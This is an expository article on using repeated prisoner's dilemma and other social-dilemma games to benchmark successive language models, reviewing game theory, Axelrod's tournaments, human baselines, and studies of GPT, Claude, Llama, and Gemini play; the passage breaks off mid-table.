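# Repeated social-dilemma games as a benchmark for successive language models

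## Repeated social dilemmas and why they were proposed as tests for AI

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which economists, psychologists and biologists have used for decades to study how self-interested parties cooperate or fail to. More recently, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. The model receives the rules and payoffs as text, answers with a move, learns what the other player did and moves again, often for about ten rounds. Some researchers want to run the same set of games on every new model to track whether models are becoming more cooperative and better at playing.

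### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call the payoffs below the "conventional values". The row player's points come first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Any four payoffs in this order make a prisoner's dilemma. From highest to lowest, theorists call them the temptation (5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). For the repeated game, they usually also require the reward to exceed the average of the temptation and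 the sucker's payoff, here 2.5, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, uses a version with three players. Each player starts with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. Every unit in the pot returns half a unit to each player, contributor or not. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A player who holds back while the other two contribute ends with 2, and the others end with 1 each. A lone contributor ends with 0.5, and the others end with 1.5 each. In every case, a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.5, losing half a unit whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gets back 1.5. Economists call taking a share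 of the pot without contributing "free-riding".

### What repetition changes

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first known experiment with the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025), the mathematician John Nash sent them comments on a draft, in which he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that could always continue for another round. The theoretical answer depends on which kind is being played.

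Take the open-ended case. After each round there is a continuation probability, written δ, that another round follows. Suppose the other player uses grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who cooperates throughout can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then, since the other will never cooperate again, 1 in every later round, which makes 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

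3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the gain from one defection, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from exploiting a partner and the payoff from mutual defection. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) write the threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the reward and punishment payoffs. With the payoffs above, g is 1 and the threshold is again 0.5.

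That threshold is low, since a game with δ = 0.5 lasts two rounds on average. Above it, two grim players have no reason to deviate, but neither do two players who always defect, and theory alone does not determine which outcome occurs. The formula also leaves out the sucker's payoff, which matters to a player who is unsure what the other will do. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also consider a stricter test, called risk dominance, under which grim trigger must still be the better choice when the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this raises the threshold to 0.6.

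Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so each should defect in it. Round nine then cannot influence round ten, so each should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, applies whenever both players know that the game cannot go beyond some fixed number of rounds. Standard theory therefore gives different answers for two prompts that have the same expected length and differ only in whether they say "the game lasts ten rounds" or "after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another".

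Few people follow the argument in practice, and philosophers have raised many objections to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes one of its stranger assumptions, that even after a long run of mutual cooperation, each player must still expect the other to defect on the next move because defecting is rational. If a player instead thinks there is some chance that the other simply reciprocates, the conclusion no longer holds, and cooperating until near the end can be rational. So a language model may understand the game very well whether it defects from the start or cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth.

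### Five strategies and two tournaments

A few simple rules recur in the literature, both as descriptions of how players behave and as fixed opponents (programs that play the same way against every model). The five below are all memory-one strategies, in which each move depends only on the previous round. The four letters in the last column give the move (C for cooperate, D for defect) after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting the other player, and after mutual defection.

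| Strategy | Rule | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | C C C C |
| Always-defect | Defects whatever happens | D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other's last move | C D C D |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the first defection, then defects for good | C D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates first, repeats its move after 5 or 3 points, switches after 1 or 0 | C D D C |

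Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, made tit-for-tat famous through computer tournaments that are the obvious precedent for a shared test of AI players. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first tournament as a "primer" on playing the repeated game well. Each of fourteen invited programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504, and the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a second tournament, in which the 62 entrants had been able to study these results but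 did not know how long the matches would last, and tit-for-tat won again.

The design's strengths were a single set of payoffs and rules, open entry, and a score that anyone could recompute. But later work suggests that the winner depended on the set-up more than it first appeared. Rapoport and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore the player it is facing, so a ranking by pairings won would have put it last in the first tournament. They also worked through all 756,756 ways of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, with a final among the group winners. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these tournaments and the original runner-up won 30 percent.

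Chance also played a part in tit-for-tat's win. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had finished third in 1980, won 31 percent. When they flipped 1 percent of moves at random, Borufsen's program finished tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. When they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, the best of the 1980 entries came sixteenth, behind strategies mostly produced by machine training rather than designed by people.

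The program that came second in 1980 dropped to twelfth in the rerun, and its surviving code did not set one variable to zero at the start of a match. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug but could not establish whether it had affected the original result.

The best strategy in these tournaments depends on the opponents. Constant defection does best against opponents that ignore history, while steady cooperation does best against those that all play grim trigger.

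### The case for giving these games to AI systems

The practical argument for these tests is that language models have started to act for people alongside other agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) mentions shopping assistants that complete purchases and emerging marketplaces where AI agents negotiate on both sides. If a model gives way too easily, or starts a conflict that a reciprocating partner would have avoided, the person it represents is worse off.

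Existing tests measure little of this. Of the hundreds of benchmarks that popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two on settings with several agents. One was Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The other was a group of knowledge tests on finance, though it seems doubtful that these should count. A buyer comparing models by their published scores would learn almost nothing about how the models treat a counterpart, though a good deal about their coding and mathematics.

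Games also have built-in scoring. The payoffs set what each player gets for every combination of moves, whereas people have to judge whether a chatbot's reply was considerate, and they disagree. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, researchers can even compute the highest possible score and measure how far short of it a model fell.

Repeated games also take less work to run on language models than on people. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers published or written over about two decades. Affonso, working alone, collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models playing 38 games. Because the prompts are text and the opponents are programs, the same battery can be rerun on each new model, and Affonso designed it with that in mind.

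The prisoner's dilemma is probably the most written-about game in the social sciences, which is a problem for using it to test language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts 62,000 results for the name on Google Scholar. The text that models learn from very likely includes many copies of the payoff matrix, the argument for defecting and the praise of tit-for-tat. A good answer to the textbook version may therefore be recall, and a tester has to change the numbers and the story to check.

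### How people play

The other attraction of these games is that human data exist for comparison, though the data give a range rather than a single number. Affonso cites a pooled cooperation rate of about 37 percent for single-round prisoner's dilemmas, and an average contribution of 37.7 percent of what players hold for public goods games. In repeated games with a known end, according to Affonso's reading of the literature, cooperation declines and typically settles at 10 to 20 percent in the final round.

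Cooperation rates depend heavily on the payoffs. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Cooperation varied mainly with the risk of cooperating alone in one-shot games, and mainly with the temptation to defect on a cooperator in games with a fixed number of rounds. In the one-shot experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected, between 5 and 42 percent of subjects cooperated once they had some practice, depending on the payoffs. A human baseline from one payoff matrix is therefore of limited use for judging a model that plays another.

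Dal Bó and Fréchette have the most complete record of open-ended games. Their subjects played many separate repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table shows the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a game, grouped by the two thresholds derived earlier.

| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
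| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is also risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Theory predicts the direction correctly but leaves much of the subjects' behavior unexplained. Even where cooperation can be an equilibrium, about half of the subjects defected in the first round.

People also had to learn what the continuation probability meant for them. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising it from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases opening cooperation from 49 to 62 percent among beginners, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth game. A model that starts each game with an empty prompt resembles a beginner in having no earlier partners to learn from, but its training data may include more game theory than any subject in the sample had read. It is therefore unclear whether to compare the model with beginners or experienced players, and a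 study that chooses one group should explain why.

The strategies always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together account for most human play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which the survey reports estimates. Win-stay lose-shift, which theorists favour, never accounts for a sizeable share of play.

### Cooperating readily and playing well

Studies of language models most often report the cooperation rate, the share of a model's moves that are cooperative under a stated game, prompt and opponent. A higher rate does not always mean better play, as the following table shows. It gives the points from ten rounds at the payoffs above, when the player knows the number of rounds and the opponent is a fixed program.

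| Opponent | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Best possible score | Cooperation rate of best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 32 | 90% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | 30 | 32 | 10% to 90% |

A player who always cooperates with an unconditional defector gets the worst possible score, earning nothing while the defector earns 50 points. A player who always defects against a reciprocator loses more than half of the points available. The result in the last row is peculiar to these payoffs. Exploiting win-stay lose-shift every second round earns an average of 3 points per round, the same as mutual cooperation, so players with very different cooperation rates can tie for the top score.

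Cooperative disposition is how readily a model cooperates under given instructions. Strategic ability, a separate property, is how well the model understands the game, adapts to incentives and opponents, and earns points. A model may cooperate because it has worked out that its opponent reciprocates, or because it cooperates with everyone, and only changing the opponent can show which. The two properties also seem to vary separately across models. Affonso reports that models have similar scores for coordination and depth of reasoning but very different cooperation rates. Disposition also need not be fixed, since Tewolde and colleagues saw recent models defect in every one-shot dilemma but cooperate once contracts or mediators gave them an incentive to.

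This distinction matters when comparing successive models. Suppose a company's old model cooperates on 50% of its moves in a ten-round game with an announced end, and its new model on 5%. The new model may be less inclined to cooperate. It may also have followed the backward induction that the old model missed, or it may expect worse of its opponents, perhaps correctly. The cooperation rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, which call for different responses from whoever deploys the model.

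More cooperation is not obviously better for the public. Players who cooperate in a game benefit each other, but they can harm people outside it. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in this sense, and their customers would be better off if both defected by cutting prices. Affonso cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without anyone programming them to.

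## Akata and colleagues: the first battery of repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for this kind of test in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They posted a first version in May 2023, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as players, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final article, with five models, two years later. Earlier in May 2023, Phelps and Russell (2023), in *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics*, had already assigned GPT-3.5 various personas and made it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues ran a broader test, in which several models played more than a hundred different games with one prompt.

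### The prompt

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness (the software that sends the prompts and records the moves) has to restate the whole game every round. Akata and colleagues used a prompt with three parts. The first part contains the rules, which state that the model is playing ten rounds with the same player and give both players' points for each of the four possible outcomes, one sentence per outcome. The second part is the history, with a line for each earlier round showing both moves and both scores. The third part asks whether the model chooses Option J or Option F, and the harness takes the next token (roughly, the next word) as the move. The other player receives the same text with the payoffs from its own side. The harness then adds both moves to the history and asks again.

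The letters J and F replace words such as "cooperate" and "defect", whose meaning or association with the textbook game might influence a model's choices.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, so that each model always gave its most likely answer. They also limited each answer to one token, so the models could not reason in writing first. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so the same prompt now tests something rather different.

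The five models were GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The team also tried smaller versions of Llama 2 and the open models MPT and Falcon, but left them out of the main experiments because these models picked the first option listed more than 95 percent of the time, whatever it was.

### Scores by type of game

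All the games were two-by-two (two players with two options each), and the researchers sorted them into six families. In win-win games, one outcome is best for both players. Biased games reward matching moves, but the players prefer different matches. In second-best games, both players do better by settling for their second choice. Unfair games favor one player, and cyclic games have no stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma and its close relatives are the sixth family.

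Each model played every other model and a copy of itself. The article gives a total of 1,224 matches, 63 of them in the prisoner's dilemma family. Three models would produce that total, with nine pairings for each of 136 games, but five models would produce 3,400 matches. The figure was probably left over from the 2023 version. If so, the prisoner's dilemma scores come from only seven payoff tables.

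A model's score is the number of points it earned divided by the number it would have earned if both players had played purely for its benefit. GPT-4 scored highest in every family of games. In the prisoner's dilemma family it scored 0.871, ahead of text-davinci-003 (0.841), Claude 2 (0.838), text-davinci-002 (0.807) and Llama 2 (0.731). GPT-4 scored higher in win-win games (0.992), where the right choice is obvious, and lower in biased games (0.798) and second-best games (0.763), where players have to accommodate each other.

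This measure rewards exploitation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model scores highest by defecting while its partner cooperates. With the payoffs Akata and colleagues used for their closer study, two players who always cooperated would score only 0.8 each.

### GPT-4 never forgives

For that closer study, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. The five models played each other, copies of themselves and three simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. The table gives each model's cooperation rate against these programs and against its own copy, and its average points per match across all eight opponents.

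| Model | Always-cooperate | Defects once | Always-defect | Own copy | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51 |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51 |
| text-davinci-003 | 10% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 63 |
| Claude 2 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 73 |

GPT-4 played a strategy very close to grim trigger. It cooperated in all ten rounds with any partner that did the same, but after a single defection it defected for the rest of the match. Against the program that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 scored 0 in that round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Forgiving the program would have lowered GPT-4's score to 72 but raised the two players' combined total from 100 points to 154.

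Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 "plays generally better than all other agents". GPT-4 did score above the other players' average of about 61 points, but Claude 2 scored more than GPT-4, and the always-defect strategy scored 80, more than any model. Three of the eight players never defected, which made defecting unusually rewarding. Claude 2 scored 98 points against each of them, while GPT-4 scored only 80.

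The perfect cooperation of Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 is suspicious. In the battle of the sexes, the other game that the team studied closely, both models chose Option J in every round, even when they had the role that favored Option F and their partner always chose F. They seem to have simply picked the first option listed, like the smaller models that the team had excluded. If so, their 100 percent cooperation rate reflects the order of the options and has little to do with cooperation. Text-davinci-002 still scored 0.807 in the prisoner's dilemma family, so a respectable score on this measure may not require much understanding.

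The researchers varied the prompt in many ways to test whether it caused GPT-4's unforgiving play. They shuffled the options, changed the letters, counted in points, dollars or coins, added two cover stories, stated explicit goals, lengthened the game and put the payoffs into words. When GPT-4 played the program that defected once, mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10 percent for every combination of letters and units except two, both of which used coins. The article concludes that the behavior did not depend on the prompt. That seems broadly right for GPT-4, although using coins as the unit should not have made a difference.

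Two changes to what the prompt said about the other player had larger effects. When the prompt said that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against such a player. When the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after the defection, as people tend to do in similar experiments. So its failure to resume cooperation without this prompt depended partly on how it interpreted the first move.

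GPT-4 also did not change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked any mechanism for backward induction. Another possible reason is that it had to answer in one token, which left no space to reason back from round ten.

### Failing to take turns

The battle of the sexes is a coordination game. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both go to the football, the football fan gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both go to the ballet, the numbers are reversed. If they go separately, neither gets anything. People who play it repeatedly often settle into taking turns.

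Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one worth more points to GPT-4. GPT-4 chose that option every time. The players therefore chose the same option in only five of the ten rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points, whereas taking turns would have given each player 85. Unlike the defections in the prisoner's dilemma, this was a clear mistake, since it lost GPT-4 points. The same changes of wording made no difference. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs until the other option was worth more to GPT-4, it switched to that option and chose it just as consistently.

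When asked to predict the other player's next move, GPT-4 got the alternation right from round five onward, or from round three when it read the same history as an observer of two other players. However, it did not use the prediction when choosing its own move.

The researchers addressed this by asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began to alternate in round five. It coordinated with its partner in eight of the ten rounds instead of five, which works out to 71 points instead of 50. This complicates comparisons between models, because adding one question to the harness turned a failing player into a fairly good one.

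### People against GPT-4

The team then recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of each game. The researchers told them that their opponent might be a person or a machine, but everyone played GPT-4. Each participant was randomly assigned to play both games against either the ordinary version or the version that predicted before it moved.

In the battle of the sexes, the predicting version raised the participants' average score by about 0.74 points a round, and the two sides coordinated more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but scores hardly changed. Participants were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

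Anwar and Georgalos (2026) continue this kind of experiment with a newer model in *Playing Against the Machine*, where 234 people played open-ended prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The ability to chat had the largest effect on cooperation with the AI, and one exchange before the first round was enough to produce it.

Akata and colleagues gave a comprehension quiz to their human participants, who had to answer every question correctly before starting, but did not give one to the models.

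### Checking that a model can follow the game

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) point out in *Nicer Than Humans* that almost any sequence of moves in a prisoner's dilemma could be somebody's strategy, so researchers cannot tell from the moves alone whether a model has understood the rules or is answering at random. Asking the model for an explanation does not resolve this, because a model that has not understood the rules can still generate one.

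They therefore wrote questions with known answers, of three kinds:

- **Rules:** for example, the lowest payoff a player can get in one round, or what each player earns for a given pair of moves.
- **History:** which move a player made in a given round, and how many points it earned.
- **Current state:** how often a player has cooperated so far, and its total score.

They put these questions to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in every round of three 100-round games, each time asking about all earlier rounds. With the final prompt, the models got most types of question right 80 to 100 percent of the time. An earlier prompt left out the running totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the whole history itself and did much worse on the questions about totals. Including the totals in the prompt nearly eliminated the errors.

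The team also found that too much history could make a model play worse. Against a program that always defected, Llama 2 began defecting within about five to ten rounds. With the full history in its prompt, it then drifted back toward cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50, but it kept defecting when the prompt held only the last ten rounds. The researchers used the ten-round window for all three models, though the other two played the same with the full history.

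In the main experiment, each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against programs that moved at random and differed only in how often they cooperated, from never to always. The payoffs were the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the temperature was 0.7. The models were prompted to maximize their points in the long run.

Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 percent of the time with any opponent that ever defected, and almost always with one that never did. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated up to 40 percent of the time, but above that level its own rate rose steeply. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually, cooperating 20 to 40 percent of the time even with mostly hostile opponents and never reaching full cooperation with friendly ones. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models seldom defect first and are at least as cooperative as the typical person, and that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5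 are more cooperative.

The comparison with people is the weakest part. The human figures come from earlier experiments in which people played open-ended games against each other, while the models played a fixed 100 rounds against random programs. It also takes little restraint to avoid defecting first against a random program, because one that cooperates half the time has a 75 percent chance of defecting within two rounds.

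Random opponents also do not reward cooperation. Their moves do not depend on what the model does, so constant defection earns the most. A player who does not know this has good reason to try cooperating for a while, but little reason to continue for a hundred rounds. Llama 3, which the article calls the most strategic of the three, earned about 300 of a possible 500 points against the program that always cooperated. The design can show how cooperative a model is inclined to be, but not whether it would learn to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates.

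Llama 2, the only model both teams tested, cooperated with a constant defector in all ten rounds of Akata and colleagues' games but learned to defect in Fontana and colleagues' games. Fontana and colleagues used a higher temperature and a prompt that named the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", printed running totals and announced a much longer game, so we cannot tell which difference was responsible.

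Comprehension checks are still worth running, though current models do better on them. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes a check of whether models can recognize which type of game they are in, and frontier models do this very accurately.

### Old models, useful methods

Neither study shows how current models play, because the models tested have all been withdrawn or scheduled for withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and Anthropic withdrew Claude 2 in July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the original GPT-4 snapshot was shut down in March 2026 and lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the later snapshot and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

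The methods have lasted better. The prompt, which consists of the rules, the history and a question, is easy to copy, and Affonso reuses it to compare 25 models across generations. Researchers can ask Fontana and colleagues' questions before any repeated game, and those questions would probably have exposed a model that was only picking the first option.

The two studies provide very little evidence of how models change over time. In the final article, the scores of three successive OpenAI models in the prisoner's dilemma family rose from 0.807 to 0.841 to 0.871, but their cooperation rates with the always-cooperate program fell from 100 percent to 10 percent and then returned to 100 percent. Llama 3 was much less cooperative than Llama 2, but the researchers had refined their prompt on Llama 2. Distinguishing a trend from the quirks of particular models would require many more models and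 the same test repeated on each new release.

The Llama models, whose weights are public, are the only old models that researchers can still rerun alongside new ones to extend these series. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring them. Its newer Claude models also reject any temperature other than the default, so researchers can no longer set the temperature to 0 as Akata and colleagues did.

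## Pal and colleagues: asking a model for its whole strategy

If two models cooperate in every round of a match, their moves don't show how either would have responded to a defection. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) therefore described each situation that could arise and asked the models for their move. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest using the method as a standard measure of progress as companies release new versions.

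### Five situations, fifty answers each

The prompt describes an interaction with another agent over several rounds. It lists both players' points for each combination of moves, using the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and defines the final reward as the total over all rounds. L stands for cooperating and R for defecting, and the prompt never names the game. The last lines contain either a statement that this is the first round or both players' choices and points from the previous one. The model has to answer with a single letter.

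A player can face five situations: the opening move and the move after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Pal and colleagues presented each situation to each model 50 times and took the share of L answers as the model's probability of cooperating in that situation. The five probabilities make up a memory-one strategy. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative.

| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection | Closest known strategy |
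|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

Forgiver defects only if the other player exploited it in the previous round. Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with some chance of cooperating after the other player defects. GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger exactly, and Akata and colleagues had found that GPT-4 played very close to it.

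Pal and colleagues also ran ordinary matches between the five models, telling them that the game would last at least ten rounds. All five cooperated in every round of all 15 pairings. Because their strategies differ mainly in how they respond to a defection, these matches did not show most of the differences.

### Nash, partner and rival strategies

Five probabilities are enough to calculate how a strategy would score against any other memory-one strategy. The two players' opening probabilities give the chance of each of the four possible first-round outcomes, a row of numbers v. Their remaining probabilities give a four-by-four matrix M, which contains the chance that each outcome follows each other one. If g lists a player's payoffs for the four outcomes and δ is the continuation probability, the player's average payoff per round is

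(1 − δ) v (I − δM)⁻¹ g,

where I is the identity matrix. The average counts each round in proportion to the chance that the game reaches it.

Pal and colleagues use these scores to check each strategy for three properties. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. A partner is a Nash equilibrium strategy that also cooperates fully with a copy of itself. A rival never earns less than its opponent, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

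Always-defect is a Nash equilibrium and a rival, but not a partner. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, use "friendly rival" for a strategy that is both a partner and a rival. Grim trigger is one if the game never ends, because an opponent can exploit it only once and one round doesn't change an average over infinitely many.

To test whether a memory-one strategy is a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to try 32 opponents, the memory-one strategies that make a fixed move in each of the five situations. One of these always does at least as well against the tested strategy as any other opponent could.

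Claude's strategy earns 3 points per round against a copy of itself. Against a player that always defects, Claude cooperates in the first round, and the defector gets 5. Claude then defects because it was exploited, and both get 1. After that mutual defection Claude cooperates again, and the cycle repeats. The defector averages 3 points per round, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. In an endless game nobody gains by exploiting Claude, so its strategy is just barely a partner.

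If the game can end, the defector does better because it gets each 5 before the corresponding 1. Its average is (5 + δ)/(1 + δ), which is more than 3 whenever δ is less than 1. The average is 3.01 at δ = 0.99 and 3.67 at δ = 0.5.

All five inferred strategies are partners in the endless game. With a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama are still Nash equilibria. GPT-5's and Claude's strategies fail because they always defect after being exploited and always cooperate after mutual defection. Llama's cooperates after mutual defection only about half the time, so a player who always defects against it averages only about 2.7 points.

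A yes-or-no label makes a gain of 0.01 points per round look like a serious flaw. Pal and colleagues also drew a million random memory-one opponents, and about 2 percent of them earned more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earns against itself. A user would probably care more about Claude's own score against an opponent that always defects. Claude earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, half of what it would get by defecting every round.

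### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

The researchers then changed the game to see whether the models' strategies would change with it. In the largest change, the prompt described a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 trials, Gemini cooperated eight times, and Llama cooperated every time.

For repeated games, Pal and colleagues added a line giving the probability that the interaction ends after each round: 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the stopping probability rose, as theory predicts and as people do. Gemini opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 trials at the lowest stopping probability and in fewer than half at the highest. GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting the other player fell from 43 of 50 trials to 9. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection varied without a clear pattern. Pal and colleagues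 report that any mention of a stopping probability, however small, made the older GPT-4 defect throughout in Akata and colleagues' tests, whereas GPT-4o kept opening with cooperation.

Claude and Llama hardly reacted to the size of the probability, but this matters much more for Claude. Llama played grim trigger or something very close to it, which remains an equilibrium at all four values. Claude stayed with Forgiver, which becomes steadily easier to exploit. The share of random opponents that earned more against Forgiver than Forgiver earned against itself rose from 2 percent to 22, 50 and then 100 percent. Gemini and GPT-5 adapted in the expected direction, but neither had an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values. A benchmark would therefore rank these models differently depending on whether it rewarded adaptation or equilibrium play.

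The next test increased what a player gave up by cooperating. Each player got 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, while a player who exploited a cooperator got 10 + x and left the other with 0. Defecting therefore gained a player x, whatever the other player did. The researchers tried every whole number from 0 to 10 for x. Against Forgiver, always-defect alternates between 10 + x and x, averaging 5 + x. Forgiver is stable in the endless game only if that average is no higher than the 10 from mutual cooperation, which means x can be at most 5.

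Claude kept using it up to x = 9, where a constant defector would average 14 points per round, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation. GPT-4o played close to win-stay lose-shift at x = 1 and close to grim trigger from x = 2. GPT-5 changed gradually, and its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 49 of 50 at x = 1 to 24 at x = 9. Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation. Llama's cooperation after being exploited went from 43 to 13 to 30 to 17 as x rose from 1 to 4, which is hard to explain as a response to incentives.

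At x = 10, mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation, so cooperating no longer has an advantage. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly opened with defection at this value, while the other three models still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Pal and colleagues also told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds and let them play each other with the full history in the prompt. In every match, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other models cooperated to the end.

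Those four models missed an easy gain by cooperating in the last round. Pal and colleagues add that no model applied backward induction, but it is doubtful whether GPT-5 should have. It scored 32 points against the other four models, and defecting from round nine would have reduced this to 30 against players who retaliate after a defection. The earlier defection would have raised its score only against its own copy, where it scored 28.

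GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, so it could work through the problem before giving its one-letter answer, while GPT-4o and Llama have no such stage. The result may therefore reflect reasoning more than any change in how OpenAI's models treat a partner. It is also based on a single match per pairing.

### One added sentence

The original prompt explains how the points work but does not tell the model what to aim for. In nine further experiments, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt and asked the same five questions. The table gives the closest known strategy in each case, with ≈ marking an approximate match.

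| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always-defect | Always-defect | Always-defect | ≈ Always-defect | ≈ Grim |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always-defect | Always-defect | Always-defect | ≈ Always-defect | ≈ Always-defect |
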